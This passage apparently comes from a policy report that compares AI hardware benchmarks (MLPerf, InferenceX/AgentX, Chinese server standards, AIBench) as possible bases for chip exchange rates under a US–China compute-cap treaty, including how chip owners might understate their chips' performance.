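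Several features of MLPerf could deter a Chinese chipmaker. Entrants have to publish their code and describe their chips, memory and network in detail, which is unattractive to a company that the United States might sanction further. A Chinese entrant would also compete on tests written for American hardware, with little prospect of coming first. China returned to the TOP500 list when it had a machine that could win, and its chipmakers might likewise enter MLPerf when they have a system that could win.

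Chinese models have become central to MLPerf Training. DeepSeek-V3 has been its largest test since June 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is the model used for reinforcement learning. Both are open-weight, so entrants from any country can download and work with the same weights.

MLCommons (2026) describes how it built a test from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Entrants continue the model's training from a prepared checkpoint (a saved state of the model) until its error on the validation data, measured as cross-entropy loss, falls to 3.6. The test splits text into tokens with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama models instead of DeepSeek's own. At first, this change sent far too many tokens to some of the model's expert subnetworks, and the imbalance lasted for about half of the test. The developers therefore trained the model for 50 steps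 with the new tokenizer before saving the checkpoint.

The developers also set a minimum batch size of 15,360, the peak in DeepSeek's own training, although the model ran efficiently in their trials with batches as small as 512. They wanted to prevent "hero runs" with small batches that no company would use in practice. Such a minimum would also be useful in a treaty because it leaves the owner less room to choose, but someone would have to decide whose practice counts as normal.

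Little in this test is Chinese apart from the model, DeepSeek-V3. The developers built the reference code on NeMo, Nvidia's training software, and spread the experts of each layer across 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token may go to no more than four of those servers, which limits traffic on the slower links between them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips in a single network, and Huawei would get less credit for that network if the limit counts as part of the model. Chinese negotiators could accept DeepSeek-V3 as a reference workload and still ask for a second reference implementation written for Ascend chips.

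## MLPerf Inference, MLPerf Endpoints and InferenceX

A training run ends when the model reaches its target, so MLPerf Training can report a single time. Serving a model has no such end, and the operator decides how many users share a system. Adding users raises the total tokens per second, but each user waits longer for every token.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second in total, or 31.9 for each user, and one request in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, the total fell by a factor of 61 to 804 tokens per second, but each user received 161, and nine requests in ten got their first token within 0.2 seconds.

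Interactivity is the speed that each user gets. Plotting total throughput against interactivity gives a falling curve, on which each point represents a different number of simultaneous requests.

### Curves that cross

The curves of two systems can cross. The table extends the earlier example of latency limits, in which the invented chips A and B, in groups of eight, run Llama 3 on requests of 4,000 tokens.

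| Tokens per second for each user | Total for the A group | Total for the B group | Worth of one B, in A chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13,600 | 11,100 | 0.81 |
| 65 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 7,400 | 11,000 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2,200 | 5,800 | 2.6 |

A's arithmetic capacity matters more when answers can be slow, and B's memory bandwidth matters more when they must be fast. If one state holds 100,000 A chips, its rival may hold 123,000 B chips when the minimum speed is 25 tokens per second, but only about 38,000 when it is 150 tokens per second. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the minimum speed as well as the model, the precision and the length of the requests.

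### The scenarios of MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference, the older of MLCommons' two test suites for serving language models, measures a system at up to three points on its throughput-latency curve. In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and no latency limit, so it can use the batch size that gives the highest throughput. In the server scenario, requests arrive at irregular intervals, and the system's score is the highest throughput it can reach while meeting limits on both the wait for the first token and the time between tokens. The interactive scenario works the same way with tighter limits. When MLCommons added an interactive scenario for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026, it raised the minimum token rate fivefold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026).

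Nvidia lists its best totals from that round, which on DeepSeek-R1 were 2.49 million tokens per second offline, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one. These totals don't give the shape of a single system's curve, because the entries may use different numbers of chips. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the server total was slightly higher than the offline total. A latency limit can't speed up a system, so those two entries probably differ in size or software.

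### The rounds of April and September 2026

The clearest comparison between vendors in April used servers with eight chips each, so the ratios are also ratios per chip. AMD calculated them for its MI355X, and The Decoder reports them:

| Test | Worth of one MI355X, in Nvidia B200s | Worth of one MI355X, in Nvidia B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 0.97 | 0.93 |
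| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-120B, offline | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120B, server | 1.15 | 0.82 |

On Llama 2 70B, Nvidia's B300 leads in the offline and server scenarios, and AMD's MI355X leads in the interactive one. AMD's 4% lead is small, since its partners' results on the same hardware differed from its own by up to 4%. The change in the ratio between tests is more certain than the change of leader. For every 100,000 B300s on one side, the other could hold 96,000 MI355Xs under the interactive Llama test and 122,000 under the gpt-oss server test.

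AMD submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1 in April. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* quotes an AMD representative who said the company intended to submit them later. Google did not enter its current TPU at all.

Lauri's *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (2026) says that AMD did submit results for DeepSeek-R1 in the next round, which MLCommons released on 16 September. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 MI355Xs had the highest total throughput on this model in both the offline and server scenarios. Nvidia's largest systems had 288 chips, so the result shows only that one MI355X was worth at least 0.56 of a GB300. On gpt-oss-120B, Nvidia's GB300 led among both 8-chip and 72-chip systems, while on Llama 2 70B AMD's platform was faster than Nvidia's older GB200.

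A table from Nvidia gives both throughput and chip counts for four of its own products on DeepSeek-R1:

| Chip | Number of chips | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip | Worth in GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 288 | 2,705,130 | 9,393 | 1 |
| B300 | 16 | 137,067 | 8,567 | 0.91 |
| B200 | 8 | 58,913 | 7,364 | 0.78 |
| GB200 | 288 | 2,091,190 | 7,261 | 0.77 |

The GB300 and the B300 use the same generation of silicon. The main difference is that the GB300 comes in groups of 72 chips with a fast shared network, and the B300 in groups of eight. On this test, the larger group performs about 10% better per chip.

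Software had a much larger effect than the network. In April, Nvidia's partner Nebius ran DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario at 2.7 times the throughput Nvidia had reported six months earlier on the same type of hardware. A state that had kept the old software for its official test could have held 2.7 times as many chips under a cap. The rival might not have noticed, because the old result was good when Nvidia published it.

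### MLPerf Endpoints

MLCommons first showed a successor, MLPerf Endpoints, at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, and version 1.0 followed in November. According to MLCommons, a test program sends requests to a web address and times the answers. It repeats this with different numbers of simultaneous requests to measure the whole curve, recording the wait for the first token, total throughput and speed for each user.

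Companies may change the parallelism and batch settings for each point. One fixed setting would make a system look slower than it is at most points, because no single arrangement works best everywhere. According to a study of the serving system TaiChi, cited by Nexithon Technologies, running prefill and decode on the same chips works best when users want the first token quickly but tolerate slow output after it. Separate groups of chips for the two stages work best when users can wait for the first token but want the rest quickly.

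A company has to measure at least seven points, and MLCommons draws the results as steps instead of a smooth line. David Kanter, a co-founder of MLCommons, says in Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026) that this prevents performance from being misstated by 20% to 30%. A smooth line between two points could show a speed that the system never reached, for example because it runs out of memory in between.

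Steps protect buyers from exaggeration, but under a cap they would help an owner who wants a low rating. Suppose the treaty sets the minimum speed at 65 tokens per second per user, and the owner of the A chips measures its group only at 25 and 100. Only the point at 100 meets the minimum, so the A group gets credit for 7,400 tokens per second instead of the 11,100 it could deliver at 65. One B then appears to be worth 1.5 A chips instead of 1.0. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring a measurement at the agreed speed.

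Companies can submit entries all year, publishing a few points at first and adding better ones as their software improves. Other members still review the entries, and MLCommons audits them. Under a treaty, continuous entry would change the exchange rate every few weeks unless the parties agreed on fixed dates for updating it.

Testing through a web address also hides the hardware. A buyer of cloud services doesn't care which chips produce the answer, but an inspector would have to confirm that the declared chips were doing the work and that all of them were being used.

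### One Vera Rubin, 2 or 28 GB300s

The first version of Endpoints uses coding sessions and business workflows in which an AI agent works through many steps. Nvidia (2026) reports that the median context length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The test compares the agent's tool calls with reference values and uses a separate set of programming problems to check that faster serving has not made the model worse.

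Nvidia compared Vera Rubin with GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open model, at a minimum speed of 50 tokens per second per user:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second in total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Power (kW) | 101 | 60 |

In the Kimi K3 result, one Vera Rubin chip is worth 28 GB300s. Nvidia advertises the ratio per kilowatt, which is 11. According to HardverFokusz.hu, a Vera Rubin system was 95% ahead of GB300 in September's MLPerf Inference round. Across the seven MLPerf Training tests, one Vera Rubin was worth 1.4 to 2 GB300s. If one state held 100,000 Vera Rubins, its rival could hold about 195,000 GB300s under the September result and 2.8 million under the Kimi K3 result.

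The figure of 28 is probably too high for most purposes. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Vera Rubin one. The GB300 system handled only one request per chip and ran at 56.2 tokens per second, somewhat above the minimum speed, so a measurement closer to the minimum might have shown a higher total throughput. A lower minimum would also have let the system use larger batches. But even if such details accounted for half of the gap, the two chips would still differ far more on this workload than on the others.

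*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates one GB300 at about 25 H100s for agentic work, although the GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. It also rates the GB300 at 1.9 B300s, while the measured DeepSeek-R1 results give 1.1. These are model estimates, but they fit the pattern of the Kimi K3 result, in which large groups of chips with a fast network have an advantage in long agentic sessions. The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, compares that increase with 2.6× growth in ordinary computing capacity.

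### InferenceX and AgentX

In MLPerf, chipmakers and their partners test their own systems, whereas SemiAnalysis, the firm that estimated Huawei's chip production, runs the InferenceX benchmark itself. It uses more than 1,000 chips, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that the software, commands and parallelism settings for every data point are public, as are the logs, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat a run. SemiAnalysis reruns a test whenever its configuration changes, for instance after a software release.

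A treaty would benefit from this division of labour, because an owner who doesn't run the test can't lower the score by running it badly. The scores would still tend to understate what the chips can do. SemiAnalysis mainly uses public releases of serving software, because it wants to measure what ordinary customers get, and a leading laboratory may have faster software of its own.

InferenceX began with requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which imitates programmers working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes four steps:

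1. A program records the timing and length of requests and responses in the sessions of users who have agreed to this.
2. SemiAnalysis deletes the text and replaces it with codes, one for each block of 64 tokens. The codes show where two requests in a session begin with the same text, without revealing the text.
3. The test software fills the blocks with artificial text and rebuilds each session, including the pauses and any subagents (helper agents working in parallel).
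4. It replays many sessions at once for an hour and repeats this with different numbers of sessions.

The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. More than 95% of the input repeats earlier text from the session, so a system that has kept its key-value cache needs to prefill only about 7,000 new tokens. Performance then depends heavily on where the system stores the caches and how quickly it can fetch them.

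The storage company WEKA and Nebius served 512 coding sessions on eight B300s. With shared flash storage for the caches, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as it did with the chips' own memory alone, when 60% of its prefill work was repetition. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to choose a case that shows a large benefit. Still, equipment outside the chip could change an exchange rate between chips severalfold. AgentX limits how much of a server's main memory each test may use, in proportion to the number of chips.

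AgentX also makes every model generate exactly the recorded number of tokens, so it needs no tolerance for answers of different lengths. Many systems speed up decode by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them. Because AgentX's text is artificial and meaningless, these predictions would succeed at an unrealistic rate. SemiAnalysis therefore measures the success rate separately and imposes it on the run.

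### Whose usage counts

The first AgentX dataset contains 393 sessions from SemiAnalysis' internal collection, all from people using the same American product for the same kind of work. SemiAnalysis left out sessions with fewer than 20 requests, which removes quick questions, and sessions with more than 10 subagents at once, which removes large teams of agents. The request lengths are also specific to Claude. Another model might solve the same task with longer answers and fewer tool calls, but AgentX runs it with Claude's pattern.

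Quilici and colleagues argue that long agentic sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models. If they are right, AgentX is more realistic than fixed-length requests. It is probably the best public imitation of agentic coding, but it would be a weaker basis for a treaty because either side could dispute the choice of workload. A Chinese negotiator could ask for recordings from Chinese coding tools or consumer chatbots. An American negotiator might object that a cap meant to slow the development of dangerous models should use the decoding done in reinforcement learning, where no user is waiting and batches can be large.

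Of the 22 models on InferenceX's list, 19 come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and several of these companies support the project. But the chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, with none from Huawei or any other Chinese manufacturer.

The recording method could nevertheless help two rivals who don't want to show each other their workloads. Each could hand over coded traces of its own use, and they could test both sides' chips on both sets. The lengths and timing in the traces would still reveal something about how a laboratory works. Each side could also select traces that make its own chips look slow, so the other would want to draw the sample itself.

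### The vendors' part in writing the tests

Both leading chipmakers helped to design Endpoints. Nvidia said it was driving the definition of the benchmark, and The Decoder observed that the emphasis on fast agentic work suits Vera Rubin, which Nvidia built for such workloads. AMD (2026) writes that it has been involved "since day 1" in defining workloads, rules and infrastructure. According to Koparkar, Nvidia has since led on all the agentic tests. That doesn't prove bias, since a company that judged market demand correctly would design both its chip and its proposed test for the same work.

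The vendors influence InferenceX as well, although SemiAnalysis calls it vendor-neutral. Nvidia maintains AIPerf, the program that generates AgentX's requests, and Quilici and colleagues thank many engineers from Nvidia and AMD for their contributions. Within months, developers had proposed more than 70 improvements to public serving software, using AgentX as the benchmark. Most of these should also speed up real services, but chips whose makers take part get them first.

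MLCommons, a non-profit with more than 125 members, tries to balance their interests in working groups where competitors often share the work. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) records that, for the April round, engineers from Nvidia and the benchmarking company Krai led the group that wrote the video test, and engineers from Dell and AMD created an image-recognition test. The working group has co-chairs from different companies. In April one was Frank Han of Dell, which sells servers with chips from several manufacturers. Miro Hodak, a co-chair in September 2025 according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), also co-wrote AMD's guide *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (2026). The people who write the rules therefore also prepare entries, and the main protection is that their rivals do the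 same.

This arrangement probably works well between Nvidia and AMD, which watch each other closely, but it gives less protection to companies whose interests neither shares. Nvidia and AMD both make GPUs with large external memories, so neither has much reason to object to a test that suits GPUs in general. The first Endpoints results came from AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and Nvidia, with no Chinese chipmaker among them. A treaty's working group would need to include Chinese engineers with equal rights from the first draft.

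### The xPU-athalon study

Researchers at Harvard University and Meta compared a wider range of designs in *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They studied eight platforms: Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first Gaudi, and chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. They criticise MLPerf for offering little support for specialised accelerators, though MLCommons calls its suite "architecture-neutral".

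The study combines calculations from datasheets, measurements of Meta's Llama models, tests of single operations and readings of electrical power. The Cerebras CS-3 is one huge chip made from an entire silicon wafer. Groq's chip has only 0.23 GB of memory, but it is extremely fast because it sits on the chip itself. The first two columns of the table follow from the paper's specifications, and the last from its measurements with Llama 3.1 8B and small batches:

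| | Peak compute, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s | Measured speed per token, relative to the H100 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 63 | about 6,300 | 4.4 |
| Groq | 0.1 | 24 | 3.3 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The last column compares whole systems, and the researchers measured Groq and SambaNova through online services, so it can't serve as an exchange rate between single chips. In a 16-bit format the model is about 16 GB. Groq needs around 70 chips to hold it, while one H100 has more than enough memory. For Llama 3.1 70B, the number of accelerators needed ranges from 2 to 576 across the platforms. A treaty that included such designs would have to rate the smallest group of chips that can run the model.

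The peaks in the first column should also be read with caution. The paper lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice the 16-bit figure in the draft treaty, but lists the TPU v5e at its 16-bit speed, so the peaks don't all refer to the same number format.

The best platform changed with batch size, sequence length and model size. With Llama 3.1 70B and sequences of 128,000 tokens, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use at small batches. As batches grew, it fell behind SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU. With the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the H100 and the MI300X were already among the best choices at a batch size of one. The researchers calculated these results because they could not vary the batch size on all their machines. Groq was among the best for decode when they assumed that communication between chips took no time, but not when they included that time.

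Tests of single operations gave even less stable ratios. Groq's chip was 1.6 times as fast as the H100 at calculating sines, 14 times as fast at multiplying matrices and 300 times as fast at reciprocal square roots. A basket of small operations would be easy to run and specify, but its result would depend almost entirely on the weight given to each operation.

Golden and colleagues also switched off standard software optimisations on the H100, which made each token take up to 2.14 times as long. A state under a cap could do the same to lower the measured performance of its chips. Less common chips might perform poorly even without such manipulation, because their software can be hard to get working. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq chips took about a year and a half, and in the end only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

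The researchers rejected testing through a web address alone because they needed measurements from the machines themselves. To measure power on the Cerebras and SambaNova systems, they had to work with administrators with special access rights. Such readings might show that an H100 is doing less than it could, since it draws about 20% of its rated power when idle and 50–60% during decode. They would show less about a CS-3, which draws 80% of its rated power when idle.

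## China's benchmark standards for AI servers

China has a national standard for testing the performance of AI servers, and the Chinese subsidiaries of two American chipmakers helped write it. It covers much of what MLPerf covers, but it assigns testing to someone other than the owner of the chips.

### One text in three bodies

The text first appeared as T/CESA 1169, a standard of the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), an industry group. IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States, published a version as IEEE 2937 in 2022. The Chinese government issued the national version, *GB/T 45087-2024*, in November 2024 as a recommended (voluntary) standard. SESEC's *China's Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems*, an article from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, calls this process a trial of developing a standard in China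 and internationally at the same time. SESEC dates the CESA version to 2019, but its full number, T/CESA 1169-2021, suggests 2021.

Huawei leads the working group behind the text, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Chip and System Research Working Group*. The deputy leaders are the AI company Yitu and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a government institute. More than two dozen organisations drafted the national version, including CESI, Huawei, the server maker Inspur, the chipmakers Cambricon and Enflame, and large users of AI such as China Southern Power Grid. Intel and AMD took part through their Chinese subsidiaries. SESEC named Nvidia as a participant while the work was under way, but Nvidia is not on the final list of drafters, and it isn't clear why.

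American chipmakers can therefore agree with Huawei on a test method, at least when they want to sell chips in China. Their agreement doesn't commit the US government to anything, and none of them faced a cap on its chips.

### What the drafters objected to

According to SESEC, the drafters had three complaints about existing tests, among which they listed MLPerf, LINPACK and several Chinese benchmarks:

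- General server specifications usually measure only total running time and energy, which don't describe an AI server well.
- Public models and data sets are a poor guide to how a server will perform in a particular industry, such as finance.
- The tests measure only steady operation and ignore the real environment and condition of the system.

Not all of this applies to MLPerf. Its inference tests, for example, include a scenario in which requests arrive at irregular intervals. The complaints also didn't come only from companies that had done badly. Inspur had won all 16 data-centre categories in the closed division of MLPerf Inference in April 2022, according to Huanqiu's *MLPerf最新发榜,浪潮AI服务器囊括数据中心推理全部冠军* (2022).

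The second complaint matters most to a buyer, since a bank cares how fast a server runs the bank's own models. Two states, however, would have to run the same models.

### How the national standard compares with MLPerf

The standard covers single servers, clusters and supercomputers, with separate methods for training and inference. Several of its main features resemble MLPerf's:

| | GB/T 45087-2024 | MLPerf |
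|---|---|---|
| Test modes | Closed and open | Closed and open |
| Who runs the test | A tester sets the jobs, and the owner supplies the system and assists | Each entrant tests its own system, and competitors review the results |
| Workloads | Nine types of task | Named models, some of them new each year |
| Code disclosure | Binding rules for training and for inference | Entrants publish the code needed to repeat a result |
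| Automatic model design (AutoML) | Binding requirements for training | No such test in the current training suite |

The separate tester is the difference that would help most under a cap, because an owner would find it much harder to select its slowest run. But the standard defines the system under test as the hardware together with its low-level code, machine-learning framework and compiler. The owner provides all of these, so it could still supply slow software.

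The clock is another weak point, because the standard defines timing as reading the current time from the system under test. If the owner made that clock run 10% fast, a 60-minute run would appear to take 66 minutes. The chips would look slower than they are, and the owner could hold 10% more of them. To prevent this, inspectors would need to time runs with their own clock.

The mix of tasks could change the rating even if everyone tested honestly. Five of the nine types of task involve images: image recognition, object detection, semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), face recognition and reading printed characters. The other four are recommendation, language, speech and tasks that combine several kinds of data. In MLPerf Training, by contrast, five of the seven current tests use language models.

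Suppose that the five image tasks are compute-bound for the invented chips A and B, the other four are memory-bound, and negotiators take the geometric mean of all nine. One B is then worth 0.65 of an A. If the negotiators drop face recognition and character reading because they duplicate other image tasks, one B is worth 0.75 of an A, and the number of B chips allowed against 100,000 A chips falls from 153,000 to 133,000. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but negotiators would still have to choose which task types to count, and which model to run for each, before they could use the list as a basket.

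AutoML makes comparison harder still. The software tries many model designs and keeps the best, so two systems given the same job may train different models. A poor result could come from the chip, the search software or bad luck.

The standard's guidance on measuring energy is optional. Energy measurement is more established in MLPerf, since *MLPerf Power* (2024) draws on 1,841 measurements and on rules that more than 20 organisations developed. An exchange rate based on throughput doesn't require energy figures, but inspectors could use them to spot a chip working below its capacity.

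Networks may get their own tests. CESA's 2025 draft standard, *基于光互连的智能算力集群测试方法*, sets out tests for AI clusters connected by optical fibre, either directly or through electrical or optical switches. Under a cap, American negotiators would have more reason than Chinese ones to ask for such tests, because a rating that ignored the network could understate the performance of a large cluster such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

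### AISBench

The committee responsible for the national standard also developed test tools and set up a working group called AISBench. In June 2024, 24 companies agreed to work together on the standard, the tools and a system for evaluating servers in particular industries. Huawei has since adopted the AISBench tool for its own chips. Ascend's *性能测试*, a page of Huawei's documentation, recommends the AISBench tool because Huawei will retire its own benchmark tool in 2026.

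AISBench can test a model already running on a server by sending it requests, much as MLPerf Endpoints does. Users can control how fast the requests arrive, and can supply their own data or generate artificial data. Its documentation includes worked examples for Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 800I-A2. Both measure how well a model solves mathematical problems, and neither gives a speed. Even so, a tool that already works with chips from both countries would save negotiators some effort, and each side could check its code first.

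CESI holds a patent that may cover parts of the standard's inference test, and has promised to license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Inspectors working under a treaty would probably need a free licence.

### The AIIA benchmark and ITU-T F.748.11

A second Chinese benchmark effort began in 2017 in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which had 728 members by 2022. Zhang (2022) presented the benchmark in *The evaluation of Artificial Intelligent chips* on behalf of the China Academy of Information and Communication Technology, a government think tank. Chip companies can use it for third-party testing. Ten chips from seven companies, including Cambricon, Baidu and Huawei's chip division HiSilicon, were tested in 2020, and six chips from four companies in 2021. Two editions of a Chinese catalogue of AI chips had 90 entries in total, of which only eight had been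 evaluated with the benchmark.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved a related text, Recommendation F.748.11, in August 2020. The Recommendation's models include ResNet-50 for images and BERT, an early language model. BERT has to fill in missing words with 71.2% accuracy, the same target as in MLPerf at the time.

F.748.11 measures speed at a specific batch size, whereas MLPerf Training lets entrants choose one. F.748.11 also fixes the sequence length for BERT inference at 128 tokens. Under a cap, a fixed batch size would stop an owner from choosing one that suits its chips badly. But whoever set that size would largely decide the exchange rate, as the earlier example of chips A and B showed. Testing at several sizes and counting each chip's best result would be fairer to both sides, provided the treaty set a latency limit.

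ITU's list of texts in this field, *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark*, still gives the 2020 version of F.748.11. The agency has since added F.748.18, which covers AI clusters and includes an appendix on fixed and customisable configurations. ITU's *Technical specification for artificial intelligence cloud platforms* (2024) includes tests of single computing operations. These tests have the same weakness as those in the xPU-athalon study, where the ratios for single operations were too unstable to base an exchange rate on.

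China is also setting national standards for measuring AI performance and building dedicated measurement centres, according to MLex's *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality*. Such a centre could act as the separate tester that the server standard calls for, which would be enough for a Chinese buyer who distrusts a vendor's figures. Under a cap, however, a Chinese state laboratory would share the chip owners' interest in a low rating, so American inspectors would have to take part in the tests.

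### AIBench and its criticism of MLPerf

The most detailed Chinese criticism of MLPerf came from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, working with partners that included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *AIBench Training*, argued that MLPerf had no method to justify its choice of tasks, models and data, and that a suite with so few tests could mislead buyers and designers. They built a suite of 19 tasks from a survey of search engines, social networks and online shops, then compared it with the MLPerf Training suite of 2020:

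| | AIBench | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 19 | 8 |
| Operations per forward pass (millions) | 0.09 to 282,830 | 0.21 to 29,000 |
| Parameters (millions) | 0.03 to 110 | 5.2 to 110 |
| Epochs needed | 6 to 96 | 3 to 49 |
| Time-consuming functions | 30 | 9 |
| Instructions per cycle, as a share of the maximum | 0.02 to 0.77 | 0.02 to 0.74 |
| Use of the chip's memory, as a share of the maximum | 0.08 to 0.61 | 0.08 to 0.61 |

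AIBench's models were clearly more varied. But a few extreme tasks can widen a range, and the figures don't show how much computing time companies spend on each task. The last two rows also weaken the case, because they show that the two suites covered almost the same range of arithmetic and memory traffic, which largely determine the exchange rate in the roofline model. The measurements came from Nvidia GPUs, so they are weak evidence of how other designs would behave.

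A comparison of Google's TPUs with Nvidia's GPUs supports the criticism better. Tang and colleagues chose three of the 19 tasks for ranking hardware. On image classification, an eight-core TPU v3 system trained the model in 5.8 hours, while the fastest GPU, a Titan RTX, took 76 hours. A basket that contained only this task would have rated one TPU system at 13 Titan RTXs, but the full basket would have given no rate because the TPU couldn't run the other two tasks.

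Even the figure of 13 depended on equipment and software outside the chip. With the PyTorch framework and ordinary hard disks, the TPUs took two to four times as long as the GPUs because they spent most of the time waiting for data. Solid-state disks made them about 5.3 times as fast, and switching to Google's own framework, TensorFlow, multiplied their speed by about eight again. An owner who wanted a low rating could have understated the system's speed by a factor of about 40 by submitting the first setup, which used standard software and working hardware.

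The choice of the three tasks also has drawbacks. Running all 19 tasks five times would have taken 45.5 days on the researchers' hardware, so they looked for a faster subset whose results varied by less than 2% between runs. Results for 3D face recognition varied by 37%. The subset cut the training time by 64%, but it contains no language task, and image classification takes 97% of the remaining time. If negotiators scored chips by total time, the other two tasks would barely affect the score.

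MLPerf has changed a great deal since then. Its training suite now includes DeepSeek-V3, which has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in either suite compared. MLCommons (2025) added DeepSeek-R1, the speech recognition model Whisper and a small Llama model to the inference suite in a single round. MLPerf also has a set procedure for proposing and approving tests, which partly answers the complaint about method. The training suite still covers fewer kinds of task than AIBench did, but that matters less for a treaty concerned mainly with large language models.

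Chinese experts also disagree with one another. The drafters of the national standard listed the AIIA benchmark and BenchCouncil, the organisation behind AIBench, alongside MLPerf among the benchmarks they found inadequate.

### Who could host a common text

IEEE has already published one version of the Chinese standard, as IEEE 2937. In June 2026 it also approved a standard with performance metrics and evaluation methods for systems that run large language models (IEEE, 2026). But publication doesn't guarantee use, since American chipmakers still release their results through MLPerf four years after IEEE 2937 appeared. IEEE is also based in the US, which could be a problem for China because US sanctions might one day restrict Huawei's part in the work.

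The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in which national standards bodies take part. An American body provides the secretariat, according to the committee's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), but the committee passes most resolutions unanimously. In November 2025 MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, reported that two of the committee's standards on testing AI systems cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples. This gives MLCommons some standing in the committee without ruling out a Chinese method, because a standard can cite several examples. The committee would run into difficulty once it had to choose a single workload.

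China has a precedent for relying on an ISO/IEC text to rate computers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Minimum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades for servers* (2023), a draft national standard, lists an ISO/IEC standard for servers among its essential references. The draft covers ordinary servers but not supercomputers, so the precedent doesn't extend to the machines that a treaty would cap.

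The ITU is the most natural host for an agreement between governments, because its members are governments. But its F.748.11 standard is so old that nobody would now choose the models in it to represent AI computing.

ISO/IEC is probably the best of the three for the parts of a method that change slowly, such as the tester's role, the definition of the system and the rules on disclosing code. None of the three is well suited to choosing the models. The Chinese text took about three years to go from an association standard to a national one, and MLPerf can replace several of its tests within a year. The two states would have to keep the list of models, the batch sizes and the weights in a separate document that they could revise themselves.

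## DeepSeek models on Huawei and Nvidia chips

Engineers have already run one workload, the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, at scale on both American chips from Nvidia and Chinese chips from Huawei. The published results are detailed enough to calculate exchange rates between the two companies' chips.

### Huawei's results for DeepSeek-R1

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. They used 256 of the 384 chips in one CloudMatrix384 system. The chip is the Ascend 910C, which the paper calls the Ascend 910. Each chip is a package of two dies, which the paper counts as one chip. Counting dies instead would halve every rate below.

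Separate groups of chips handled prefill and decode. Prefill used six groups of 16 chips, with ten of the model's expert subnetworks on each die. Decode used one group of 160 chips, with one expert on each of its 320 dies. The experts were the model's 256 different ones, 32 duplicates to even out the load, and 32 copies of a shared expert that processes every token.

In prefill, each chip processed 16,384 tokens at a time, from prompts of 4,096 tokens. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 tokens per second per chip is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts. Without that assumption, the result was 5,655 tokens per second per chip.

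Decode throughput depended heavily on the latency limit and the length of the requests:

| Limit between tokens (ms) | Prompt length (tokens) | Answer length (tokens) | Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 128 | 2,733 |
| 50 | 2,048 | 256 | 112 | 2,360 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 256 | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 | 4,096 | 256 | 24 | 974 |
| 15 | 4,096 | 256 | 8 | 538 |

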